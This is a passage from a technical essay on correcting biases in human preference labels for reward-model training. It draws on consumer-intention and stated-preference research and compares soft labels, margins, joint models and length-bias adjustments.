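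Kalwani and Silk also re-analysed several sets of purchase data. For durable goods, purchase rates rose in a straight line with stated intention, as Morrison's formula implies. For branded packaged goods, they found a threshold, so two straight lines with different slopes fitted better than one. Preference labels could have a threshold too. Tenants might be no more likely to send a draft that raters call "slightly better" but much more likely to send one that raters call "much better", and a single straight line would then be wrong for both. Plotting users' choices against the labels before choosing a formula would reveal such a threshold.

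Many forecasters use simple rules instead of a model. Jamieson and Bass (1989) compared several ways of adjusting answers about new products. The choice matters even when two rules fit past data almost equally well. In the kettle survey, 123 people bought. The purchase rates for each answer reproduce that number exactly, and a rule that counts 75% of the "definitely" answers and 25% of the "probably" answers gives 125. For toasters, the kettle rates predict 150 buyers and the rule predicts 175. A developer who has calibrated on only one kind of prompt can't tell which of two such rules to use on another kind.

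### When intenders change their minds more than others

In Morrison's model, everyone is equally likely to change their mind. *Predicting behavior from intention-to-buy measures* (Bemmaor, 1995) lets that probability differ between people who said they would buy and people who said they wouldn't.

Suppose 20% of people say they will buy, and these intenders have an average true intention of 0.6, while everyone else averages 0.1. The expected share of buyers is 20%. If half of each group draws a new intention from the whole population, the averages become 0.4 and 0.15, and the expected share is still 20%. But if half of the intenders draw new intentions and nobody else does, the expected share falls to 16%, so the survey overstates sales even though everyone answered honestly. The share could range from 12%, if all the intenders and none of the others change, to 28%, if the reverse happens.

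The same thing could happen with labels if one kind of response makes a better first impression. Raters who pick a charming email may be more likely to reconsider than raters who pick a plain one. Asking a sample of both groups again a day later would show whether this happens.

### Adding information about people and products

Morrison's and Bemmaor's models make the same forecast for everyone who gave the same answer. Sun and Morwitz built a model that also uses personal and product characteristics, so it can predict which intenders will buy.

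Their treatment of exaggeration is simple. Each person has a true intention and, with some probability, also an answer that they would give regardless of it. The stated intention is the higher of the two. For cars, the estimated probability of overstating was 4.78% on average. About 9.87% of households said they would buy, so the share with a true intention, $t$, roughly satisfies

$$1 - 0.0987 = (1-t)(1-0.0478)$$

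which gives 5.3%, close to the 5.0% that bought. On this account, the total was too high because about one household in twenty would have said yes whatever it intended. More educated respondents were less likely to overstate. Overstatement was more common for personal computers, which were new and desirable at the time.

The second part of the model predicts purchases from the same characteristics and from anything that changed after the survey. It allows for a correlation between true intentions and purchases, which Sun and Morwitz estimated at 0.74 for cars and 0.54 for computers. They fitted all three models on one sample and predicted purchases in another:

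| What people said | People | Bought | Morrison | Bemmaor | Sun and Morwitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car within a year | 95 | 42 | 38 | 52 | 43 |
| No car | 905 | 9 | 114 | 43 | 10 |
| Computer within 6 months | 82 | 59 | 50 | 52 | 61 |
| Computer in 7–12 months | 168 | 64 | 59 | 62 | 65 |
| No computer | 855 | 13 | 29 | 45 | 14 |

Morrison's model predicted 138 computer purchases, close to the actual 136, but only because two errors nearly cancelled. It predicted too few purchases among people who said they intended to buy and too many among everyone else. For cars, it predicted 152 purchases when people made 51.

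The car comparison may be unfair to the older models. The two samples were nearly identical, with about 10% of households intending to buy a car and 5% buying one in each. A plain table of purchase rates from the first sample would therefore have predicted between 47 and 50 purchases in the second, but Sun and Morwitz didn't include such a table in the comparison. If they had fitted Morrison's bias term to the earlier purchases, his total should also have been close to 50.

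The new model's real advantage is in predicting individuals. Sun and Morwitz report that it correctly predicted whether car intenders would buy 92% of the time, compared with 74% for Bemmaor's model and 69% for Morrison's. Predicting that no intender would buy would have been right 56% of the time. The 92% is surprisingly high for a model that uses a household's yes-or-no answer and characteristics such as income, since Juster's much finer probabilities explained only about 18% of the variation in car purchases. Among people who didn't intend to buy a car, the model was right 94% of the time, compared with 99% for predicting that nobody would buy.

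For preference labels, the equivalent of a household's characteristics would mostly be features of the two responses, such as their difference in length. A developer has more need to know which labels to correct than which raters will change their minds.

### How much a yes-or-no answer can tell

In *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002) concluded that intentions need a conversion scale and that asking for probabilities would be more useful than asking for a yes or no. Manski (1989) gives the reason in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, the working paper for a 1990 article.

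Manski made the most favourable assumption possible, that people know the exact probability that they will do something and say yes if it is at least one half. People who say yes then do it between 50% and 100% of the time, and people who say no do it between 0% and 50% of the time. If a share $q$ says yes, the share who do it must lie between

$$\frac{q}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{q}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

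If 80% of people answer yes, the share who actually do it can be anywhere from 40% to 90%. In Manski's most extreme example, everyone has a 51% chance of doing something, so nobody makes a mistake by saying yes, but only about half do it.

Demographers had treated smaller gaps as inconsistencies that needed explaining. In a 1970 US survey, 40.5% of women said they intended to have more children, and 34.0% had more within five years. The demographers suggested that the women might have failed to foresee hard times. But by Manski's formula, any share from about 20% to 70% would have been consistent with the women making the best predictions they could from what they knew in 1970.

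Not all the data that Manski examined fell within the limits:

| What people expected | Did it, of those who said yes | Did it, of those who said no | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men: working a year later | 80% | 42% | Yes |
| Men: academic courses | 67% | 6% | Yes |
| Men: vocational courses | 16% | 3% | No |
| Women: more children | 66% | 12% | Yes |
| Women: next child within two years | 41% | 29% | No |

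The failures may occur because some people say yes when they merely think something is possible. If they say yes whenever the probability is at least 0.3, then when 80% say yes, the true rate could be anywhere from 24% to 86%. Manski also warns that a shared event can push results outside the limits. If a college closes, everyone who planned to attend it will be wrong, and surveying more of them won't help.

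The limits apply to preference labels if raters imagine being the tenant and click the draft they would be more likely to send. If 80% click A, a reward model will learn a score gap of 1.39, but tenants might send A anywhere from 40% to 90% of the time, which corresponds to gaps from −0.41 to 2.20. Since A's share could be below or above 50%, the labels don't show which draft tenants would send more often. Even if every rater clicked A, we could conclude only that tenants would send it at least half the time.

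This uncertainty doesn't arise under the Bradley–Terry assumption that a rater with a 60% chance of sending A clicks A 60% of the time, because the share of clicks then equals the average probability. Showing raters the same items again is a partial test of Manski's rule. Raters who follow the rule give the same answer every time, so frequent changes would count against it. Consistent answers wouldn't show that raters follow it, because raters who are certain also repeat their answers.

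A calibration sample removes most of the uncertainty. If tenants send the draft that a rater clicked 65% of the time, whichever draft it was, an 80–20 split predicts that

$$0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.35 = 59\%$$

will send A. Asking raters for probabilities would also work if they reported them accurately, since the average probability is then the expected share.

Graded labels help less than they seem to, because raters may use different cutoffs between grades. Manski has the same worry about answers of "yes", "no" and "uncertain".

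### Choosing now or predicting a later choice

Manski also distinguishes asking people how they expect to vote from asking how they would vote today. People answer the first question by predicting a choice they will make with more information, and the second by choosing with what they know now, so even a perfectly rational person can answer the two differently.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the landlord is reasonable, in which case the courteous draft A is slightly better for the tenant, by 1 point. Otherwise the landlord will stall, and the blunt draft B is better by 3 points. Asked which draft they will wish they had sent, a tenant should answer A, because that is more likely. Asked which draft to send now, they should answer B, because A's expected advantage is

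$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

"Which response is better?" could mean either question. If the criterion is the tenant's preference after the landlord has replied, part of the gap between labels and criterion may come from this ambiguity, and a calibration function would wrongly treat that part as bias. Labelers should therefore be asked to predict the criterion.

### Using labels to sort people

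*Combining stated and revealed preferences* proposes a method that uses people's answers to sort them into types, then measures how each type behaves. This method doesn't require stated preferences to be accurate at all.

Suppose an assistant has a detailed mode, which half of its users turn on, and users send 70% of the long drafts it produces. A developer might conclude that tenants like long drafts. But people who turn on detailed mode probably like detail more than others do. If the developer asks users how likely they would be to send drafts of various lengths, the answers may reveal two equally common types:

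| Type | Share of detailed-mode users | Share of all users | Long drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes detail | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Prefers brevity | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Weighting the last column by the share of all users gives 55%, which is the rate to expect if everyone received long drafts. In general, if $D$ is 1 when the person sends the draft and $P$ stands for their stated answers, the expected rate for drafts of length $x$ is

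$$\mu(x) = \int E[D \mid X = x, P = p]\, dF_P(p)$$

All users could exaggerate wildly without affecting the result, as long as users who behave differently also answer differently. The method fails if users who prefer brevity claim to like detail because it sounds more serious. It also assumes that the types capture everything that affects both the choice of mode and the decision to send a draft.

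When the answers and the behaviour come from different samples that can't be matched person by person, the paper derives a range for $\mu(x)$ instead of a single value. This could help developers who can't link their survey answers to their usage logs. The two samples must represent the same population, so the method doesn't help if paid raters supply the answers and tenants supply the behaviour.

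### Calibration functions for money values

Economists often correct stated amounts with a calibration factor, which is the real amount divided by the stated amount. The simplest proposal is to use a factor of one half for everything. Murphy and colleagues attribute this to a panel that advised the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

Halving is a poor rule for a typical case. In the median comparison that Murphy and colleagues collected, people stated 1.35 times what they paid. Halving reduces that to 0.68 times, which turns a 35% overstatement into a 32% understatement. In proportional terms, halving brings the amount closer to the truth only when the original ratio is above $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The median ratio across Atozou and colleagues' 462 comparisons is also about 1.41, so halving would have made the error worse in about half of them.

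A more flexible approach lets the correction depend on who is answering. *Statistical bias functions and informative hypothetical surveys* (Blackburn, Harrison and Rutström, 1994) studied yes-or-no questions about buying several private goods. A bias function predicts the gap between hypothetical and real answers from people's characteristics. Even a large bias does little harm if the function predicts it accurately. Suppose first-time buyers say yes 30 percentage points too often and experienced buyers 10 points too often. A survey split evenly between the two groups then needs a correction of 20 points, and a survey of only experienced buyers needs 10.

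In *Cvm-X*, Fox, Shogren and colleagues (1998) calibrated survey answers against experimental auctions of irradiated and non-irradiated meat. The calibration factor was 0.67 to 0.69 for people who favoured irradiation and 0.55 to 0.59 for people who initially disliked it. A stated value of $1.00 would be corrected to about 68 cents in the first group and 57 cents in the second. Using a single factor of 0.62 would understate the first group's value and overstate the second's, by about 9% each.

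The factor can also depend on what else is available. In *Calibration of the difference between actual and hypothetical valuations* (1998), List and Shogren compared hypothetical and actual bids in a field experiment. The average factor was 0.4 when they auctioned a good alone and 0.3 when other goods were present. Using 0.4 where 0.3 was right would leave the corrected value a third too high. They concluded that calibration depends on both the good and the context.

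### Whether a correction carries over

None of this evidence supports applying a number from consumer research to preference labels, or even applying a correction from one kind of prompt to all the others. Fox and colleagues similarly suggested that calibration may be specific to each good. Kalwani and Silk found that even the shape of the relation between intentions and purchases differed between durable and packaged goods.

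There is less evidence than the amount of research on stated preferences would suggest. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, searched more than 7,000 publications on choice experiments and found that only 2.7% were related to hypothetical bias or to whether results hold outside the experiment. They identified 56 articles that tested a way of reducing the bias. Some of these, including several on cheap talk, only compared two hypothetical versions of a survey. Researchers often have no real choices to compare the answers with.

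Developers are better placed to study transfer because they can measure users' actual choices on many kinds of prompt. For example, they can fit the function on emails, code and recipes, then use it to predict users' choices on travel questions. Leaving out each kind of prompt in turn would show how large the errors are on kinds not used to fit the function. If these errors are about as large as they are without any correction, the developer should correct labels only for the kinds of prompt in the calibration sample.

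### A calibration function for pairs of responses

A function for preference labels needs to correct both overstatement and distortion. One natural choice is a logistic formula, which can't produce impossible probabilities:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{user chooses A})}{P(\text{user chooses B})} = k\,g + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots$$

$g$ is the score gap implied by raters' labels, and each $d$ is a difference between the two responses, such as how much longer A is than B. A value of $k$ below 1 shrinks every gap, and each $c$ corrects the weight that raters give to one feature. The formula has no constant term because every term must change sign when A and B are swapped.

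In the earlier example, the courtesy gap was 1.39 for raters and 0.62 for tenants, and the length gap was 0.85 for raters and 0 for tenants. Setting $k$ to 0.45 corrects the courtesy gap but would leave a length gap of 0.38, so the longer draft needs a correction of −0.38. For a draft that is both longer and more courteous, raters' gap would be 2.24 if the two preferences add up. The formula reduces this to 0.62, so 65% of tenants would send it, the same as if it were only more courteous.

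With $k$ alone, the best fit to the two gaps is about 0.33. The function would then underestimate the share of tenants who send the more courteous draft (61%, when the true figure is 65%) and overestimate the share who send the longer one (57%, when the true figure is 50%).

A low $k$ can mean that raters exaggerate or that users choose carelessly. Joint estimation with a scale factor can help separate these causes. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting what users will choose.

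### Building a calibration sample of AI responses

These steps adapt the consumer research, and nobody appears to have tried them on preference labels:

1. Recruit people who have the task. For the deposit email, these are tenants in real disputes. Ask them to label pairs of drafts, and later record the criterion for the same pairs. Paid raters should label those pairs too, so that the developer can separate the gap between saying and doing from the gap between raters and tenants. Some tenants should skip the labelling, since being surveyed can change what people do.
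2. Sample pairs from each kind of prompt and each size of score gap. A purely random sample would contain too few rare but important prompts and too few of the high-scoring responses that training tends to produce. If medical prompts make up 5% of real use and 25% of the sample, each should count one fifth as much in overall averages.
3. Spread the collection over several weeks. A court ruling on deposits could change every tenant's choice at once, and a sample from that week alone would mistake the effect for a fault in the labels.
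4. Record the covariates, meaning the other variables that might explain the gap. These include differences in length, formatting, courtesy and flattery, the kind of prompt, and the rater's expertise and certainty. Sun and Morwitz note that their model needs at least one variable that affects only the bias and at least one that affects only true intentions. For labels, the side of the screen might affect only the bias, and how long the tenant has waited for the deposit might affect only the true preference.
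5. Fit the function on part of the sample and test it on the rest, keeping all the choices from one person in the same part.

The sample size needed depends on how finely the developer wants to correct. If 60% of users choose the response that raters preferred, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 choices, 5 points with 400 and 2.4 points with 1,600. Dividing the choices by five kinds of prompt and four sizes of score gap makes 20 groups, so collecting 400 choices per group would take 8,000 in total. If each user makes ten choices and the correlation between one user's choices is 0.1, the 8,000 choices contain about as much information as 4,200 independent ones.

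A formula with a few coefficients needs less data than a separate rate for every group, because all the pairs help to estimate each coefficient. The developer can also pull uncertain estimates towards the average, much as Morrison's model does with individual answers. Suppose $k$ averages 0.5 across kinds of prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a small sample of legal prompts gives 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. The weight on the legal sample should be

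$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.2$$

which gives a $k$ of 0.46 for legal prompts. With more legal data, the estimate would move closer to whatever those data show.

When no past data exist, Sun and Morwitz suggest running a small pilot study or using data on a closely related product, and assuming plausible values only as a last resort. A version of their model with assumed values predicted car purchases almost as well as the full one. However, they chose the correlation of 0.53 because it predicted best among the values they tried, and a developer without outcome data couldn't choose a value that way.

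### When to refit

The developer should refit the function whenever the meaning of a label may have changed, for example after hiring new raters, rewording the question or adding a certainty follow-up. The developer also needs to collect new pairs for each new version of the assistant, since its responses may differ from each other in ways the old sample didn't cover.

Between those events, a small monthly sample can show whether the function still works. If the function predicts that users will choose the preferred response in 60% of 300 new pairs, the observed share should fall between about 54.5% and 65.5% in 19 months out of 20. A single month outside that range may be chance, but two in a row on the same side are a good reason to refit. The developer should also check each kind of prompt separately, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall share.

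## Training a reward model on corrected labels

A calibration function estimates how users would choose between two responses, and the developer must then incorporate that estimate into the reward model. Some corrections have only the same effect as changing one training setting, so it helps to know which are worth the work.

### Which corrections change the assistant

Suppose raters overstate every preference by the same factor, so that the right score gaps are $k$ times the ones the reward model has learned. Multiplying every score by $k$ turns the training objective into

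$$k\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = k\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

where KL is the assistant's distance from the reference model. The $k$ outside the brackets doesn't affect which assistant comes out best, so correcting the scores has exactly the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. If labels put the preference for A at 80% and 60% of users choose A, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.41, and $k$ is about 0.29. Applying that ratio to every gap is the same as leaving the labels alone and raising $\beta$ from 0.10 to about 0.34.

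Some developers instead use the reward model to choose among several responses that the assistant writes to each prompt, keeping the one with the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which response they keep.

Uniform overstatement matters more when the developer adds the score to another reward. Suppose code earns one point for passing its tests and 1.39 points for a tidy style that raters like. Tidy code that fails the tests then scores higher than untidy code that passes. If the style is really worth 0.41, the code that passes should score higher, and changing $\beta$ won't correct the ranking.

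| Error in the labels | Effect when picking the best of several responses | Effect on training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same factor everywhere | None | Same as a lower $\beta$ |
| Factor differs between kinds of prompt | None | Pushes too hard on some prompts |
| Extra weight on a feature | Can change the winner | Teaches the assistant to produce the feature |
| Factor differs between raters with different tastes | Can change the winner | Favours the more emphatic raters |

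Developers should therefore spend most of their effort on the last three rows, and on features above all.

### Estimating stated and real choices together

Transport economists have a well-developed method for separating these errors. Records of real journeys can't show how many people would take a train that doesn't run yet. If journey time and price rise together, the records also make it hard to tell how much travellers value time and money separately. A survey can vary time and price independently, but its answers may be biased. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa fitted one model to both kinds of data in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). They found that commuters' stated intentions predict how they travel if the model corrects for bias and error.

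Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to people choosing between rail, bus and car. In simplified notation, the value of an option is

$$V_{\text{real}} = b\,x + a\,w, \qquad V_{\text{survey}} = \mu\,(b\,x + c\,z)$$

The vector $x$ contains features such as travel time and cost, and their weights $b$ are the same in both formulas. The term $a\,w$ applies only to real choices and $c\,z$ only to survey answers, so $c\,z$ can capture a preference that people express only in surveys. The scale factor $\mu$ is below 1 if survey answers are noisier than real choices. The researchers choose the values that maximize the joint probability of both sets of choices. To forecast, they use the first formula and add survey terms only for services that don't exist yet.

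The new service in the study was more trains with high-grade cars. The model predicted that these would raise rail's share of trips by 3.9 percentage points. It also reproduced rail's current share almost perfectly, but this doesn't test the method, because the constants fitted to real choices guarantee the match.

The crucial assumption is that both sources share the same weights. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) explains a test of this assumption that Swait and Louviere published in 1993. The researcher fits a model to each source separately, then fits one model to both with shared weights and a free scale factor, and checks whether sharing the weights makes the observed choices much less probable. Hensher and his co-authors count more than a dozen such tests, few of which seriously rejected the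 assumption.

Morikawa and colleagues don't report this test, but their published log-likelihoods are enough to calculate it. The statistic is 14.3, and with four shared weights, any value above 7.8 counts against sharing at the usual 5% level. The true threshold is probably somewhat different, because many passengers answered several survey questions. The trouble comes from the value of an hour on a business journey, which was about 1,500 yen when estimated from real trips and about 400 yen when estimated from the survey. The joint model's estimate was 560 yen, much closer to the figure from the survey, which supplied 434 of the 689 choices.

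This could easily happen with preference labels. A developer might have 100,000 labels and 2,000 real choices. If the two sources imply different weights for a feature but the model fits a single shared weight, the labels will mostly determine it.

### Features that need separate weights

Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999), in *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, show how to handle such a disagreement. They combined hypothetical car choices from 4,656 Californian households with 607 actual purchases. The two sources could share weights for price, running cost, range, acceleration and top speed, but not for body type. All else being equal, being a sports car added 2.05 points to a car's value in the survey but subtracted 0.59 in real purchases. The researchers suggest that people were tempted by sports cars while choosing in a "fantasy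 land".

The survey alone predicted that sports cars would take 12–16% of the market and sport utility vehicles 26–31%. Using body-type weights from real purchases lowered the forecasts to about 6% and 10%. The researchers consider these more reasonable, though they didn't compare them with later sales.

Real choices weren't always a better guide than the survey. Older cars pollute more, and the data on real choices couldn't separate emissions from age, so it implied that buyers liked pollution. For that one feature, the researchers used the weight from the survey. User logs can have the same problem. For example, if the assistant writes longer responses whenever it is uncertain, the logs may not separate the effect of length from that of uncertainty.

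The scale factor in the car study was 0.45, so the random part of the survey answers was about 2.2 times as large as in real purchases. But when the model allowed tastes for fuels and running costs to differ between households, the factor rose to 1.63. The apparent noise in the survey was largely disagreement between people. A low scale factor in preference labels could likewise come from raters with different tastes, and in that case hiring more careful raters wouldn't raise it.

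A developer also cannot take a scale factor from this literature, because the estimates differ between studies. Morikawa and colleagues estimated 1.33 in the rail study, which was not significantly different from 1. Hensher, Louviere and Swait cite another of Morikawa's studies, on rail and car travel in the Netherlands, in which the estimate was 0.27.

### A joint model for preference labels

The same idea carries over to the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\Delta u$ be the difference in value between responses A and B to the people who use them, and $\Delta z$ the difference in a feature that raters may overvalue:

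$$P(\text{user chooses A}) = \sigma(\Delta u)$$

$$P(\text{rater picks A}) = \sigma\big(\lambda\,(\Delta u + \gamma\,\Delta z)\big)$$

The scale factor $\lambda$ is above 1 if raters overstate every gap, and $\gamma$ is the extra weight they give the feature. This is the inverse of the calibration function for pairs, with $\lambda = 1/k$. In the deposit example, $\lambda$ is about 2.2, and $\gamma$ is 0.38 for the longer draft.

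Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one score. Here that score would be $u$. The developer would add $\lambda$ and one $\gamma$ for each suspect feature, then minimise

$$-\sum_{\text{labels}} \log P(\text{rater's choice}) \;-\; \sum_{\text{real choices}} \log P(\text{user's choice})$$

and train the assistant on $u$ alone. The labels teach the network about thousands of subjects that users' choices barely cover, while the real choices determine how much of the raters' enthusiasm for length it should keep.

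Economists often estimate the scale factor with the nested logit "trick", a workaround in standard software. *Combining RP and SP data* (Hensher, Rose and Greene, 2007) examines the biases this causes and contrasts the trick with models that allow for repeated choices by the same person. Reward models don't need the trick, because ordinary training can adjust $\lambda$ along with the model's other parameters.

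No published study appears to have trained a reward model this way. One risk is that the data contain far fewer real choices than preference labels. The developer can reduce this imbalance by giving each real choice more weight in the sum, but giving 2,000 choices a weight of 50 adds no new data, and a large network may memorise them. Fitting $\lambda$ and the $\gamma$s on real choices with the network frozen would be safer.

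The other, harder problem is that the model corrects for only the features the developer lists. If raters also overvalue confident phrasing and nobody has thought to measure it, the network will treat confidence as part of the shared value $u$. The Swait–Louviere test would help detect some of these omissions by checking whether the weights on other measurable features agree across the two sources.

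### Correcting a preference for length

Kirk and colleagues supply a real figure for one side of such a correction, the odds of 1.57 for each extra 100 characters in an opening response. There is no matching figure for choices with consequences, so suppose it is 1.10. Raters prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, and A is 200 characters longer. The developer takes out the raters' weight on length and puts in the users':

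$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} - 2\ln 1.57 + 2\ln 1.10 = 0.85 - 0.90 + 0.19 = 0.14$$

A gap of 0.14 corresponds to 53%, so the two responses are almost equally good. The same correction has quite different effects on other pairs:

| Raters who prefer A | Length of A compared with B | Corrected preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Same | 70% |
| 70% | 200 characters longer | 53% |
| 85% | 200 characters longer | 74% |
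| 40% | 200 characters shorter | 58% |

In the last row the raters' choice reverses. No change to $\beta$ could do that.

The corrected preference depends heavily on which estimate of the raters' weight on length the developer uses. For whole conversations, Kirk and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being ranked best by only 1.15. Using that estimate, the 70% preference would fall to 68% instead of 53%. The two estimates measure different things, because 100 characters add much more to a short opening response than to a long conversation. A developer should estimate both the raters' and the users' weights on responses of the length the assistant will write.

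The formula also gives implausible odds when the difference in length is large. If every extra 100 characters multiplies the odds by 1.57, a response 1,000 characters longer would have odds of 91 to 1 in its favour from length alone. Using the ratio of the two lengths instead of the difference would give more sensible results for long responses.

### Five ways to use the corrected figure

The developer now has a pair of responses, a click on A and an estimate that 53% of users would choose A. There are several ways to put the estimate into training:

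| Method | What the developer does | Gap that training aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | Counts the pair as 53% a win for A and 47% a win for B | 0.14 |
| Weight | Makes the click on A count for less | No fixed gap, always in A's favour |
| Margin | Requires A to win by a set amount | Wider than the clicks imply |
| Regression | Trains the gap to equal the corrected log-odds | 0.14 |
| Adjustment afterwards | Trains on the clicks, then subtracts a length bonus from the scores | 0.14, if the original gap was 0.85 |

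Soft labels are the most direct. If $p$ is the corrected share and $\Delta$ the score gap between A and B, the loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. Unlike an ordinary label, a soft label stops pushing once the gap is right.

A click on A raises A's score however small its weight, so weighting can't express the finding that users would choose B. It can, however, let strong preferences outvote weak ones. Suppose 70 raters think A is slightly better and 30 think B is much better. If the developer gives strong preferences three times the weight, B wins by 90 to 70.

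Margins tend to make overstatement worse. The margin loss replaces the gap $\Delta$ with $\Delta - m$, so the chosen response has to win by more than $m$ before the loss becomes small. If raters split 75 to 25 and every label has a margin of 1, the gap that minimizes the loss rises from 1.10 to 1.78, which is the gap an 86 to 14 split would produce without a margin.

A margin that depends on length can correct a distortion, however. In the example, raters give a response 200 characters longer an undeserved bonus of $2\ln(1.57/1.10)$, or 0.71. The developer adds 0.71 to the gap inside the loss whenever a rater chose the longer response, and subtracts it whenever a rater chose the shorter one:

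$$-\log\sigma(\Delta + 0.71) \quad\text{or}\quad -\log\sigma(\Delta - 0.71)$$

The bonus now accounts for part of the raters' choices, so the reward model only has to fit the rest. With a 70–30 split, the reward model learns a gap of 0.14. The bonus is the $\gamma$ term from the joint model with its value fixed in advance, and it works with ordinary clicks.

Regression reaches the same reward gap as soft labels when the target is right, and it is the natural choice when the labels are amounts, such as willingness to pay. But it penalizes errors of the same size equally, however much they change the predicted preference share. Misjudging a gap of 0 as 0.5 moves the share from 50% to 62%, which could matter a good deal. Misjudging 3 as 3.5 moves it only from 95% to 97%, but adds the same amount to the training loss.

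Adjusting scores afterwards takes the least work and is the easiest method to update when new user data arrive. It requires a feature that software can measure on every response, because training the assistant involves adjusting scores for millions of responses that no rater has seen.

For most developers, soft labels or the length-dependent margin look like the best starting point. Both keep the standard training procedure.

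### What graded labels have added

Developers have tried most of these losses, though with numbers chosen by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out the main versions. For Llama 2, Meta used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for responses that were significantly, plainly, slightly or negligibly better. Gunter and colleagues (2024) used soft labels of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. Nobody derived these numbers from what users do. A calibration sample could replace them, as in this table, where the last two columns are invented:

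| Grade | Soft label | Gap | Users who choose the preferred response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 95% | 2.94 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Better | 85% | 1.73 | 68% | 0.75 |
| Slightly better | 75% | 1.10 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Negligibly better | 65% | 0.62 | 51% | 0.04 |

The hand-picked labels exaggerate all four gaps, but not by the same factor, so raising $\beta$ would correct the top row but leave the slight preferences much too strong.

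The evidence that grades help at all is mixed. Meta removed the margin from its reward model for Llama 3, and reported that its benefit had shrunk as the amount of data grew. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared three losses on the same 6,766 training pairs, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the starting model. These are the scores on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher:

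| Loss | Trained from scratch | Started from a regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With a margin of 1, 2 or 3 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| With a weight of 1, 2 or 3 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weights did best both times, but the differences are about as large as the test's margin of error, which is at least one point either way for a single score. Starting from a regression model trained to predict how helpful raters found each response helped about as much as the weights did. The regression model alone scored 93.0.

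RewardBench also ignores the size of the gaps, so a reward model could get every one ten times too large and lose no points.

The choice of weights also seems fairly arbitrary. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), an earlier reward model, INF-ORM, used weights of 1, 3 and 10 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". "Much better" counts ten times as much as "slightly better" in INF-ORM, compared with three times as much in another system.

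How developers treat ties may matter more than the weights. *HelpSteer2-Preference* left out the 22% of pairs whose grades averaged about zero, on the grounds that they were low-confidence data that could add noise. Leaving out ties can widen the score gaps, just as dropping unsure answers can. Giving these pairs a soft label of 50% would have kept them in the training data.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression outperformed Bradley–Terry training by a large margin on the two versions of the HelpSteer2 data, across many starting models. Part of that advantage could come from the ties, which only the regression models were trained on. But separate ratings miss some distinctions. When raters compared two HelpSteer2 responses with equal helpfulness ratings, they still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

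### Learning the distance between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid hand-picked numbers by learning thresholds from the grades themselves. Their model assumes that a rater perceives the score gap with some random error and reports a grade according to where the result falls. Suppose there are five grades, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. If the true gap is 1 in favour of A, the chance of "A is much better" is

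$$1 - \sigma(2 - 1) = 27\%$$

and the chance of "A is slightly better" is

$$\sigma(2-1) - \sigma(0.5-1) = 35\%$$

That leaves 20% for a tie and 18% for the two grades that favour B. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to maximise the probability of the observed grades. If raters say "much better" freely, the threshold for that grade will move closer to zero.

Afsharrad and colleagues report benchmark results that match or beat those from margins, weights and hand-picked soft labels. On new pairs, the predicted grade was within one step of the rater's about 85% of the time. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because as many as three rater grades count as correct for each prediction.

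The approach handles raters who use the scale differently from what the developer expected well, and it keeps the ties. But the thresholds only describe how raters use words such as "much better". If every rater calls a long email "much better" and tenants are indifferent to length, the model will learn an accurate threshold and still greatly overvalue length. The researchers also prove that without an extra restraint, scores and thresholds can grow together without limit when the model fits every grade. The size of the scores therefore depends partly on the restraint, which is another reason to check the scores against users' choices before setting $\beta$.

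### Subtracting the effect of length

Most research on distortion tries to remove a feature's influence altogether. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this for length without retraining. It treats a score as the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length, and estimates the bonus from the average score of responses of similar length. If responses of about 300 characters average 1.0 and those of about 500 average 1.9, the longer ones have a bonus of 0.9 relative to the shorter ones. Subtracting that bonus from a long response that scores 1.8 leaves 0.9, which is 0.3 below a short response that scores 1.2.

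In practice, Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve, which takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses. The adjustment raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. It changed models with a strong length bias the most and barely altered the others. Assistants trained on data chosen with the adjusted scores also did better on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.

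The method's accuracy depends on its main assumption, that longer responses are no better than shorter ones on average. In the earlier example, users do value length a little, so removing all of the raters' length preference would lower the corrected figure from 53% to 49% and make the shorter response win. The error is small there, but it would grow on prompts where detail matters, such as a request for a full contract. Users' choices can show how much of the reward model's higher scores for longer responses is justified, which averages of those scores can't.

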